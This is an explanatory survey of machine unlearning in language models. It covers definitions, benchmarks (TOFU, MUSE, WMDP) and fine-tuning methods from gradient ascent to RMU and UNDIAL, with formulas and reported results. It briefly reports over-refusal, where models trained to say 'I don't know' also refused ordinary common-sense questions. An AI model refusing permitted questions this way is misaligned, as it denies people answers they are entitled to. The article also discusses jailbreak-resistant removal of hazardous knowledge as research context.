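# Fine-Tuning and Training-Free Unlearning in Language Models: Thoroughness, Utility Loss and Reliability

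## What it means for a language model to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits Cao and Yang with coining the term in 2015. Most of the early work served privacy law, where a person asks a company to delete some records and the company has to remove them from its models as well as its files. A row is easy to delete from a database, but a large language model stores what it has learned mixed together across billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably identify the ones that hold a given person's biography.

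Privacy is still a main reason to want deletion. Language models sometimes repeat personal details from their training text, and Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to erasure. Copyright is another reason, and *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles. A rather different reason is safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing knowledge that would help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks from a model before the public can use it. A user who then talked the model out of its refusals (a "jailbreak") would still not get that knowledge.

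Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, rule out the obvious remedy of retraining without the offending data, because a language model represents millions of dollars of data and computation. Deletion requests also arrive at different times. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the example of Alice, who asks for deletion under the GDPR, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to meet each request, so it must unlearn Alice's data first and then unlearn Bob's from the resulting model. Researchers call this continual unlearning, and fully retraining the model for each request is not feasible.

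An older scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines them, so a deletion request requires rebuilding only the sub-models trained on that data. This guarantees removal because the rebuilt sub-models are never trained on the deleted data. But the developer has to adopt SISA before training starts, so it can't help with a model that already exists, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also judge its storage requirements and special pipelines rarely practical for modern models. Almost all current work therefore starts from a finished model and tries to approximate the result of retraining.

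### The retrained reference

The full training data $D$ is divided into two parts. The forget set $F$ is the data the model should forget, and the retain set $R$ is the rest, on which the model should behave as before. The retrained reference is a fresh model trained by the same procedure on $R$ alone. It is the standard for perfect forgetting because it was not trained on $F$.

Training involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the formal definitions compare distributions over models. Exact unlearning requires the unlearned model to follow the same distribution as the retrained one. Approximate unlearning allows a tolerance. In a common version, borrowed from the theory of differential privacy, the unlearned model $U$ and the retrained model $T$ must satisfy, for every set $S$ of possible models,

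$$\Pr[U \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[T \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with $U$ and $T$ exchanged. With both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero this is exact unlearning. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Checking this for a large language model would require training many unlearned models and many reference models, which is too expensive. Maini and colleagues instead use one of each and statistically compare their outputs on a set of questions.

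The reference model may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, because the same facts appear in the retain set or because it can infer the answers from similar examples. An unlearned model that answers none of them correctly has therefore forgotten too much. The unlearned model must also keep its utility, meaning its performance on everything it was not meant to forget. The extreme failure is collapse, in which the model loses general ability or produces incoherent text.

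Unlearning methods are either training-based or training-free. Training-based methods update the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training designed to make the unwanted answers less likely. Training-free methods leave the weights unchanged and act when someone uses the model. They add an instruction to the prompt, filter the output, or use activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) in a chosen direction. Many training-free systems also need a gate, a component that decides whether a query concerns the forget set and so whether to intervene. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues report in *OpenUnlearning* (2025) that training-based methods attract more research.

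Some methods don't fit neatly into either the fine-tuning or the training-free family. Lizzo and Heck describe Unlearning from Logit Difference, in which the developer trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts its next-word scores from those of the main model during generation. Other methods freeze the main model and train a small plug-in module that alters its internal representations. All of these are training-free if the term only means that the original weights don't change. The name is a little misleading, since someone still has to run a training job for the forget set.

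Researchers usually distinguish removal from suppression. Removal eliminates knowledge so that nobody can recover it more easily than from the retrained reference, while suppression keeps it out of the output but leaves it recoverable. An unchanged model still contains the knowledge it had before, but fine-tuning does not necessarily remove that knowledge. Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intend, and they count several kinds of fine-tuning as suppression, including training a model to reply "I don't know". A relearning test gives better evidence of removal than the designers' intentions do. Researchers briefly train the unlearned model and check whether the forgotten knowledge comes back, and whether it comes back faster than the retrained reference can acquire it.

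### Three goals that share a name

Suppose a developer is asked to make a model forget Harry Potter. This could mean removing the influence of the seven books, as if the model had never been trained on them. A model retrained without the books would still learn that Harry attends Hogwarts, because reviews and fan sites often mention it. The request could instead mean removing all knowledge of Harry Potter, whichever texts it came from. Or the rights holder might only want the model to stop reproducing passages from the novels. A method can achieve one of these goals and fail at another.

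In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that only the first job should be called "machine unlearning". Its target is objective because the forget set is a definite list of data and the retrained model defines success. The other two depend on policy. If a model must forget how to make bombs, somebody has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also much of ordinary chemistry. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, somebody has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France, because no training set contains the answer. Yoon and colleagues would call such work suppression, editing or alignment. They don't object to the work itself, but they do object when researchers promise deletion in a paper's introduction and then measure how often the model fails to answer.

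Their strongest example is what they call derived capabilities. A developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces taken from a competitor's system without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics generally. Later the developer has to make the model unlearn the traces. If the model refuses those exact problems, it passes the usual test but keeps the skill it gained from the unauthorised data. A model retrained without the traces would lack whatever part of that skill came from them, so the strict definition requires removing the improvement even if it is useful.

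The paper also answers several objections. One is that it is enough for a model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues agree that it often is, but say this should not be called unlearning. Another is that a retrained model may make things up or still answer from other sources. They reply that unlearning does not require a model to be truthful or silent. The harder objection is that nobody will retrain a frontier model to obtain a reference. In that case, they ask researchers to state and defend a proxy, or to make a weaker claim. This is reasonable, but it means the strict term applies most easily to laboratory experiments, because a true reference is mostly available when the data was added by fine-tuning.

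Triantafillou and colleagues make a similar distinction but assign the terms the other way round. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, with a model retrained without those examples as the reference. They use "unlearning" for removing the entire concept that the examples represent, with a model trained without *any* instance of the concept as the reference. They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and one star. Plenty of circles remain in the data, so a model untrained on the forget set still recognises circles, including the two in the forget set. It fails on the star because few other stars remain. A model that has unlearned both concepts fails on every circle and every star.

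The gap between the two goals depends on how far the model memorised the examples. If a training image of a cat is labelled "chair", a model will predict "chair" for it only if it trained on that image, so untraining makes a visible difference. Untraining one ordinary cat picture among thousands changes almost nothing, and the correct way to do it may be to leave the model alone. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms built for untraining failed catastrophically when researchers supplied only part of the bad data, which suggests that the dispute is not only about terminology.

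Triantafillou and colleagues treat the removal of hazardous knowledge as a central example of unlearning, while Yoon and colleagues want to call it something else. Both groups insist that a claim of forgetting specify which model the unlearned model should match. This requirement is harder to meet when the goal is to remove a concept, because nobody can list every passage in a web-scale corpus that teaches a little dangerous virology, as Triantafillou and colleagues concede. Most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for all of these goals.

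### What the benchmarks score

Three benchmarks dominate the field. OpenUnlearning, a software toolkit that Dorna and colleagues maintain, combines them with nine unlearning algorithms, 16 metrics and more than 450 released model checkpoints. The benchmarks differ most in how much they use a retrained reference model.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, consists of about 4,000 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to cover material closely related to dangerous knowledge without including that knowledge, for instance by asking about a precursor or component of something hazardous. Unlearning should lower accuracy on these questions, ideally to the 25% expected from guessing, while preserving performance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Li and colleagues argue that a model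 with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, and that a high score alone does not make a model dangerous. The first inference is less reliable for unlearning, since a method can make a model fail a multiple-choice test by disrupting its answers without removing the knowledge.

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses a model retrained without the forget set as a reference for part of its scoring. The forget set is BBC news articles in one version and the Harry Potter novels in the other, where pages from a fan wiki serve as the retain set. Two of the six criteria concern memory, testing whether the model continues a passage word for word and whether it answers questions about the content. Both use ROUGE, a measure of textual overlap with the true answer, and lower scores are better. This can reward a model for going further than retraining would, because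 a model that refuses every question scores near zero, while a retrained model still produces some overlap through luck or general knowledge.

The third criterion is privacy leakage. A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Lee and colleagues measure how well such an attack separates the forget set from similar text that the model never saw, and express the result relative to the same attack on the retrained model. The ideal score is zero. A large negative score means that the model still treats the deleted text as too familiar, while a large positive one means that it treats the text as abnormally unfamiliar, which also reveals that something was deleted. The remaining criteria are utility on the retain set, behaviour as forget sets grow, and behaviour under successive requests.

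TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) bases its main forgetting score entirely on the reference. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. Since the authors do not exist, an ordinary pretrained model has no information about them. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then use an unlearning method to remove some of the authors. In the hardest of the three standard splits, the forget set is 10% of the data, or 20 authors and 400 questions. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned on the other 3,600 pairs, which takes little compute and is the main attraction of the design. The main limitation is that knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

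### Forget quality, worked through

One TOFU question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. The benchmark supplies a paraphrase of that answer and five false variants in the same style, one of which says romance. From these comes the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of the false answers}}{\text{probability of the paraphrased true answer}}$$

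with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. Suppose a model gives the true answer 0.60 and the false ones 0.15 on average. The ratio is 0.25, and the model evidently knows something about Montenegro. A model with no idea might give all of them about 0.30, for a ratio near 1. (These figures are only illustrative.)

The 400 questions yield 400 ratios from the unlearned model and 400 from the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections. For each value of the ratio it takes the share of questions that fall below that value in either model, and it records the largest gap, $D$, between those shares. TOFU's headline score, forget quality, is the p-value of this test: roughly, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. With $n$ questions on each side, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works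 out to

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

For the 10% split, a gap of 0.05 gives a forget quality of about 0.74, and a gap of 0.10 gives about 0.04, just under the conventional pass mark of 0.05. A Llama-2-7B model with no unlearning scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, equivalent to a gap of about a third.

A high score means that the test found no difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The score also depends heavily on $n$, so scores from different splits are not comparable. On the 1% split, which has only 40 questions, a gap of 0.20 gives a score of about 0.40 and passes comfortably, while the same gap on the 10% split gives about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

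A collapsed model can do well on this measure because the truth ratio divides one probability by another, so their overall level cancels out. If a reference model assigns every answer about Montenegro a probability of 0.30, its ratio is 0.30/0.30, or 1. A wrecked model that emits random words might assign each answer a probability of 0.0001, which also gives a ratio of 1. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a model that outputs gibberish, or even one with random weights, can score well on forget quality this way.

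They guard against this by reporting model utility next to it. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three measures (probability of the right answer, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio) to three sets of questions (on the retained authors, real authors and facts about the world). A single low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. A model that has collapsed altogether therefore gets a low utility score. However, none of the nine scores covers the forget set, so a model that produces gibberish only about deleted authors can still do very well on both metrics. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) addresses this gap by adding a classifier that checks the answers to forget-set questions for gibberish.

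The score can also improve when the model has forgotten little. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) unlearned the 1% split and saw forget quality rise from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, while the model still recited the original answers word for word. The training had made the paraphrases that TOFU scores less likely but left the original wording likely. The model still clearly failed the test at $10^{-5}$, but the example shows that a better score may not mean more forgetting. They also had the unlearned and reference models each generate answers, and measured how probable those answers were under the other model. By this measure, many unlearning methods had moved the model *further* from the reference than it was before unlearning.

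Dorna and colleagues tested 12 unlearning metrics. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget set in some form and 30 on data that did not, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups. The raw truth ratio did best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then took models that counted as unlearned under each metric and trained them again on the forget set. On a scale where 1 means that such models relearn no faster than the retrained reference, the truth ratio scored 0.43, the second-lowest of the 12.

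## How fine-tuning makes a model forget

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole answer, $p$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ordinary training minimises the loss $-\log p$, which is near zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. At each training step, the program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with a small change in each weight, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Unlearning by fine-tuning uses the same procedure with a different loss, and most of the research has gone into choosing that loss.

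### Gradient ascent

The simplest choice is to reverse the sign. Gradient ascent raises the usual loss on the forget set $F$, which is the same as minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}[\log p],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_F$ means the average over the forget set. The hope is that if training pushed the weights one way to learn these examples, pushing them the other way will undo it. The method needs no data except the forget set.

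Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to try this on large language models. They wanted to stop models giving harmful answers, and liked that developers only have to collect bad answers, not pay people to write good ones. On a small model, OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful examples had climbed to about 60 after 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with only whitespace or nonsense. It also produced nonsense for ordinary questions, repeating the word "Answer" when asked which language all people in Europe speak.

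The full method of Yao and colleagues therefore adds a term that keeps the model's behaviour on normal prompts close to the original. They used it to make Llama 2 (7B) forget the first Harry Potter novel. The share of extraction attempts that leaked the text fell from 81% to zero, and ordinary completions stayed about as good as before. But the replies to the extraction attempts were mostly one repeated character. Yao and colleagues accept this because they aimed only to stop the bad output. The result is still very different from the retrained reference, which would continue the passage in fluent English with the wrong words.

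The collapse follows from the loss. $\log p$ has no lower limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. A token's logit is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the correct token's logit is $1-p$. In ordinary training $p$ rises towards 1, so the slope shrinks and learning slows once the model knows the answer. Gradient ascent lowers $p$ instead, which increases the slope from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.999 at $p = 0.001$, so the method has its strongest effect on the logits of tokens that the model has already forgotten.

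Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, make the same point with a simple classifier, where each step on an already forgotten example still moves the weights by a constant amount. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the gradient of $\log p$ as $(1/p)\nabla p$, where $p$ is a token's probability. They attribute the problem to the factor $1/p$, which is 2 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1,000 when $p$ is 0.001. The gradient of $p$ shrinks as $p$ falls, but $1/p$ cancels the shrinkage, so the updates don't get smaller.

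Unlearning changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it does. Wang and colleagues estimated the side effects by comparing the direction of each unlearning step with the direction that would hurt performance on other data. For gradient ascent, the harm to performance on other data was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and sometimes larger. The harm was worst in the early layers, where they think the model keeps general knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which gradient ascent raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to about $10^{71}$. Perplexity on ordinary English is usually in the tens or below.

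Stopping early can help, but there is no reliable way to know when to stop. On TOFU's 1% split, Zhang and colleagues saw forget quality peak at the sixth gradient step and then drop sharply. On the 5% and 10% splits, it peaked below the 0.05 pass mark. The best stopping point varied from task to task, with no pattern they could find.

### Gradient difference

The obvious repair is to train on something worth keeping at the same time. Gradient difference, often shortened to GradDiff, adds the ordinary loss on a retain set $R$:

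$$L_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}[\log p] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}[-\log p].$$

The setting $\lambda$ fixes how much the retain set counts. At $\lambda = 0$ this is gradient ascent again.

The developer now needs retain data as well as forget data. Yao and colleagues found that if the forget set consists of questions and answers while the retain set is book text, the model can learn the shortcut of giving garbled answers to anything that looks like a question. They recommend using the same format for both sets. They also found that penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's works better than using the ordinary loss on the retain data. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, whereas the KL term compares the probabilities of all the tokens. Wang and colleagues compared several retain terms and also favoured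 KL.

Adding a retain term doesn't remove the underlying problem, because the forget term can still fall without limit. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the optimiser lowers the log-probability of a forgotten answer from $-100$ to $-200$. The total loss falls by 50 even if the loss on the retain set rises by 50. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that the forget term tends to dominate the updates.

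In experiments, gradient difference prevents only some of the damage that gradient ascent causes. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, unlearned TOFU's 5% split from a Llama-2-7B chat model. Gradient ascent reduced model utility from 0.62 to zero, while gradient difference kept it at 0.56. Model utility is an average, however, and the probability of the correct answer about *retained* authors still fell from 0.99 to 0.49. Forget quality was about $4 \times 10^{-9}$, so the model did not resemble the reference model. On the Harry Potter version of MUSE, the score for retained knowledge fell from 67 to 0.13.

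### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term instead. Their starting point was direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training models on human preferences. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer likelier relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model as it was before training. A forget set supplies only rejected answers, so they dropped the preferred half. If $q$ is the probability that the original model gave the answer and $b$ is a positive setting, the loss for negative preference optimization (NPO) is

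$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{b}\right)\right].$$

When $p$ is tiny compared with $q$, the logarithm is close to $\log 1$, so the loss has a floor at zero.

The gradient explains why this is gentler. Write $r = (p/q)^b$. Since $q$ is a constant, $\nabla r = b\,r\,\nabla \log p$. For a single example, then,

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\cdot\frac{\nabla r}{1+r} = \frac{2r}{1+r}\,\nabla \log p = \frac{2p^b}{p^b + q^b}\,\nabla \log p.$$

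The last factor, $\nabla \log p$, is the gradient that gradient ascent uses. NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a weight that depends on how far the model has already forgotten the answer.

At the start $p = q$ and the weight is 1. With $b = 1$, the weight falls to $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18, when $p$ is a tenth of $q$. When $p$ is a hundredth of $q$, the weight is about 0.02 and the example barely affects training. With $b = 0.1$ the weight falls much less, to about 0.89 at a tenth and 0.77 at a hundredth. As $b$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any $p$, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

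Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple logistic-regression model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Late in a run, taking ten times as many steps moves the weights about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but adds only a roughly fixed distance under NPO. The proof does not cover language models, and it does not show that NPO's drift ever stops.

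NPO needs the forget set and the original model's probabilities for it, and researchers nearly always add a retain term. On TOFU this combination was a large advance in 2024. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only NPO methods passed the forget-quality test on the 5% split, and only NPO with a retain term passed on the 10% split while keeping most of its utility. After they tuned the weight on the retain term, NPO with that term passed even when the forget set was 90% of the data. They also found, surprisingly, that raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility, and that forgetting got worse only above 2. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the particular facts, which is roughly how a retrained model behaves. Consistent with this, the unlearned model tended to answer questions about deleted authors in fluent sentences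 with the wrong details.

Those results show NPO at its best, and later work found several ways it can fail. Fan and colleagues saw models trained with NPO repeat phrases in some answers. They also pointed out that every example starts with a weight of 1, so NPO is close to plain gradient ascent in its first stage, when much of the utility loss happens. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) ran NPO for longer on MUSE's news articles. Results on the forget set barely changed at first, then the model briefly began to unlearn, and then it collapsed.

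Shankar and colleagues describe another problem, the "squeezing effect". Probabilities must add up to 1, so when NPO makes one answer less likely, others become more likely, including paraphrases that state the same fact. A model can therefore keep the information even after it stops using the original wording. This affects any method that makes particular tokens less likely, and it is one reason to doubt whether the knowledge is gone.

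### SimNPO and weighted gradient ascent

Fan and colleagues traced part of NPO's trouble to its use of the original model as the reference. A low $p/q$ only means that the answer is less likely than before, so NPO pushes a weakly memorised answer down by the same factor as a strongly memorised one. In their tests on TOFU's 5% split, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. Both scores pass comfortably, so length seems to have a mild effect. Memorisation had a much larger effect, and forget quality was almost zero for the most strongly memorised examples.

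Another reason length matters is that $p$ is the product of many token probabilities. In a 50-token answer, $p$ falls to a tenth of $q$ when the average token loses only about 4.5% of its probability. By then, NPO with $b = 1$ has cut the weight to 0.18, although the model may well still recite the answer.

SimNPO (simple NPO) drops the original model and adjusts for length. For an answer of $n$ tokens the loss is

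$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + p^{\,b/n}\right)\right],$$

and its gradient is gradient ascent times the weight

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{2p^{\,b/n}}{1+p^{\,b/n}}.$$

The quantity $p^{1/n}$ is the geometric mean probability per token, so the weight depends on how probable the answer is under the current model, regardless of how probable it was before. Take two answers of equal length and $b = 1$. If the mean probability per token is 0.95 for one and 0.40 for the other, the first gets about 1.7 times the weight from the first step, whereas NPO would weight them equally. The full loss also has a margin setting, which Fan and colleagues usually leave at zero because raising it can make utility fall faster.

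On TOFU's 5% split SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality against NPO's 0.79, with nearly the same utility. The news version of MUSE is more revealing. These are Fan and colleagues' results, and the best score in each column is the one closest to the retrained model's:

| Model | Forget set, recited word for word | Forget set, questions answered | Retain set, questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
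| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |

After NPO, the model almost stopped reciting the articles but could still answer most of the questions about them. SimNPO did somewhat better on both forgetting and retention, but the model still lost more than a quarter of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Gradient difference came closest to the reference on questions about the articles, but the model lost nearly half of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

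SimNPO doesn't need the original model's probabilities. In principle it needs only the forget set, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain objective, but Fan and colleagues themselves use it with a retain term.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) applies the brake to each token rather than each answer. Wang and colleagues multiply the log-probability of token $i$ by its own probability raised to a power $a$:

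$$L_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\sum_i p_i^{\,a}\,\log p_i\right].$$

The program treats $p_i^{\,a}$ as a fixed weight when it computes the gradient. With $a = 5$, the value used for the smaller TOFU splits, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.59, a token at 0.5 gets 0.03 and a token at 0.1 gets 0.00001. Training therefore concentrates almost entirely on the tokens that the model still predicts with confidence. NPO can't do this because it gives every token in an answer the same weight, including common words like "the" that the model should keep predicting.

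Wang and colleagues compared methods by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model completes correctly when given the beginning. On the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, the original model scored 0.83 on both the forget set and the retain set. They used a KL retain term with every method. Gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero, and NPO reduced both to between 0.13 and 0.14. WGA separated the two sets by far the best of these methods, scoring 0.03 on the forget set and 0.66 on the retain set. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* also reports that weighting tokens works better than weighting whole answers.

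On forget quality, however, WGA scored worse than NPO on the 5% and 10% splits with the same model, and both failed the test. Wang and colleagues still prefer WGA because it preserves much more of the retained data. That is a fair practical argument, but the failed test means that WGA removed the answers without making the model behave like the reference. Reported NPO scores also vary widely. Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO on the 5% split, while Wang and colleagues report less than 0.0001 on the same split with nearly the same model. The two papers used different retain terms, and NPO is sensitive to its settings.

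### Representation misdirection

All of these losses act on the probability of particular words, so they need a list of the words to forget. That works for a novel or a set of biographies, but less well for hazardous knowledge, because the same dangerous fact can appear in many forms. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark, acts on the model's activations instead.

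A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. RMU picks one layer and a random direction $u$, and keeps the direction fixed throughout. If $h(x)$ is the layer's activation on text $x$ and $h_0(x)$ is what the original model produces there, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left\|h(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left\|h(x) - h_0(x)\right\|^2.$$

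The first term pulls the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, whose distance from the origin is set by $c$. If it succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for every hazardous question and can't distinguish between them. The second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. Both terms are squared distances, so they can't fall below zero, unlike the gradient ascent objective, which can fall towards minus infinity.

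The first version of Li and colleagues' paper used CUT (contrastive unlearn tuning), a forerunner of RMU with the same two-part loss but a less arbitrary direction. To compute this direction, they took the original model's activation on prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and subtracted its activation on prompts such as "You are an expert at bioterrorism". They then pushed the activations of hazardous texts in that direction. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU uses a random direction instead, and can also lower biosecurity scores without much harm to MMLU, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025).

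The data are easier to gather than question-and-answer pairs. For CUT, Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set, with no WMDP test questions, and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also prepared retain sets of harmless biology and computing, but forgetting worked better without them because training on neighbouring material tended to teach the model the forgotten knowledge again. The drawback is that nothing in the retain set specifically protects ordinary biology. They also found that updating three layers was enough, which saves memory.

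After RMU, the model scores close to chance on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subject. The loss doesn't specify how the model should answer open questions about it, and the later layers have to generate text from scrambled activations, so there is no reason to expect a sensible reply or a clean refusal.

RMU is also sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues found that a middle layer worked better than an early or late one, and that a badly chosen $c$ could even hinder forgetting. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes adaptive RMU, a variant that adjusts $c$ to the size of the activations it has to displace. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that because RMU pushes activations in a random direction, regardless of what they represent, it also disturbs useful knowledge that overlaps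 with the target.

RMU did worse than NPO in most of Wang and colleagues' tests on TOFU. It did better on the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, but extraction strength on the retain set still dropped from 0.83 to 0.26. These results may understate RMU's performance, because Wang and colleagues added the same KL retain term to every method instead of using RMU's own.

### Training the model to refuse

None of the losses so far gives the model anything to say in place of the forgotten answer. Refusal fine-tuning does. The developer pairs each question in the forget set with a reply $s$ such as "I don't know" and trains on it in the ordinary way:

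$$L_{\text{refuse}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}[-\log p(s \mid x)].$$

Training a model to refuse requires questions for it to refuse, so this method suits a set of questions and answers much better than a collection of news articles. A retain set is important here too. As the model learns the refusal, the loss falls towards zero and training slows down as usual, and the model's output stays readable.

The usual failure is over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered common-sense questions with "I don't know". A company that only wants to keep certain answers from users may find this tolerable, but a retrained model would guess instead, even on the forget set.

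Refusal training looks worse when measured by what the model still retains. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that it made the answers slightly easier to extract. Extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.83 to 0.84, and on rephrased versions of the answers it rose from 0.31 to 0.43. This is less surprising given that the true answer doesn't appear in the training formula. Training changes how the reply begins, but the extraction test supplies the beginning of the true answer.

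One remedy is to use full DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one, so that training also makes the true answer less likely. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) includes this version among its methods. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained this way also refused too often.

### Self-distillation

UNDIAL (unlearning via self-distillation on adjusted logits) also gives the model a target, but takes it from the model's own predictions. Dong and colleagues argue that gradient ascent and NPO are unstable because they push the model away from certain outputs without specifying what it should produce instead. Distillation trains one model to copy another's predictions. In self-distillation, the model copies its own earlier predictions, here with one alteration.

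For each token $y$ in a forget-set text, the developer takes the original model's logits $z_0$ and subtracts an amount $\gamma$ from the logit of $y$ alone. Turning the result back into probabilities gives the target $t$:

$$t = \text{softmax}(z_0 - \gamma\,e_y), \qquad L_{\text{UNDIAL}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\sum_{\text{tokens}} H(t, p_\theta)\right].$$

Here $e_y$ is a list with a 1 in the position of $y$ and zeros elsewhere, $p_\theta$ is the new model's prediction, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction matches the target.

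Suppose the original model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.06. With $\gamma = 3$, the target probabilities are 0.31 for the memorised token and 0.41 for the runner-up, so the runner-up should become the most likely token. The other tokens keep their probabilities relative to one another, which helps the text stay grammatical. Because the target is fixed, training can converge, and extra steps do little harm. UNDIAL also needs no retain set, which is an advantage when the developer no longer has the training data.

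Dong and colleagues first tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo, a very small model with 125 million parameters, using passages it was known to have memorised. They scored the quality of its writing with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text. The original model scored 0.72. When they halved the amount of memorised text they could extract, UNDIAL scored 0.67 and NPO a similar 0.69. When they cut it to below a fifth of the original amount, NPO fell to 0.03 and UNDIAL to 0.45. UNDIAL's scores on multiple-choice tests barely changed at any unlearning strength.

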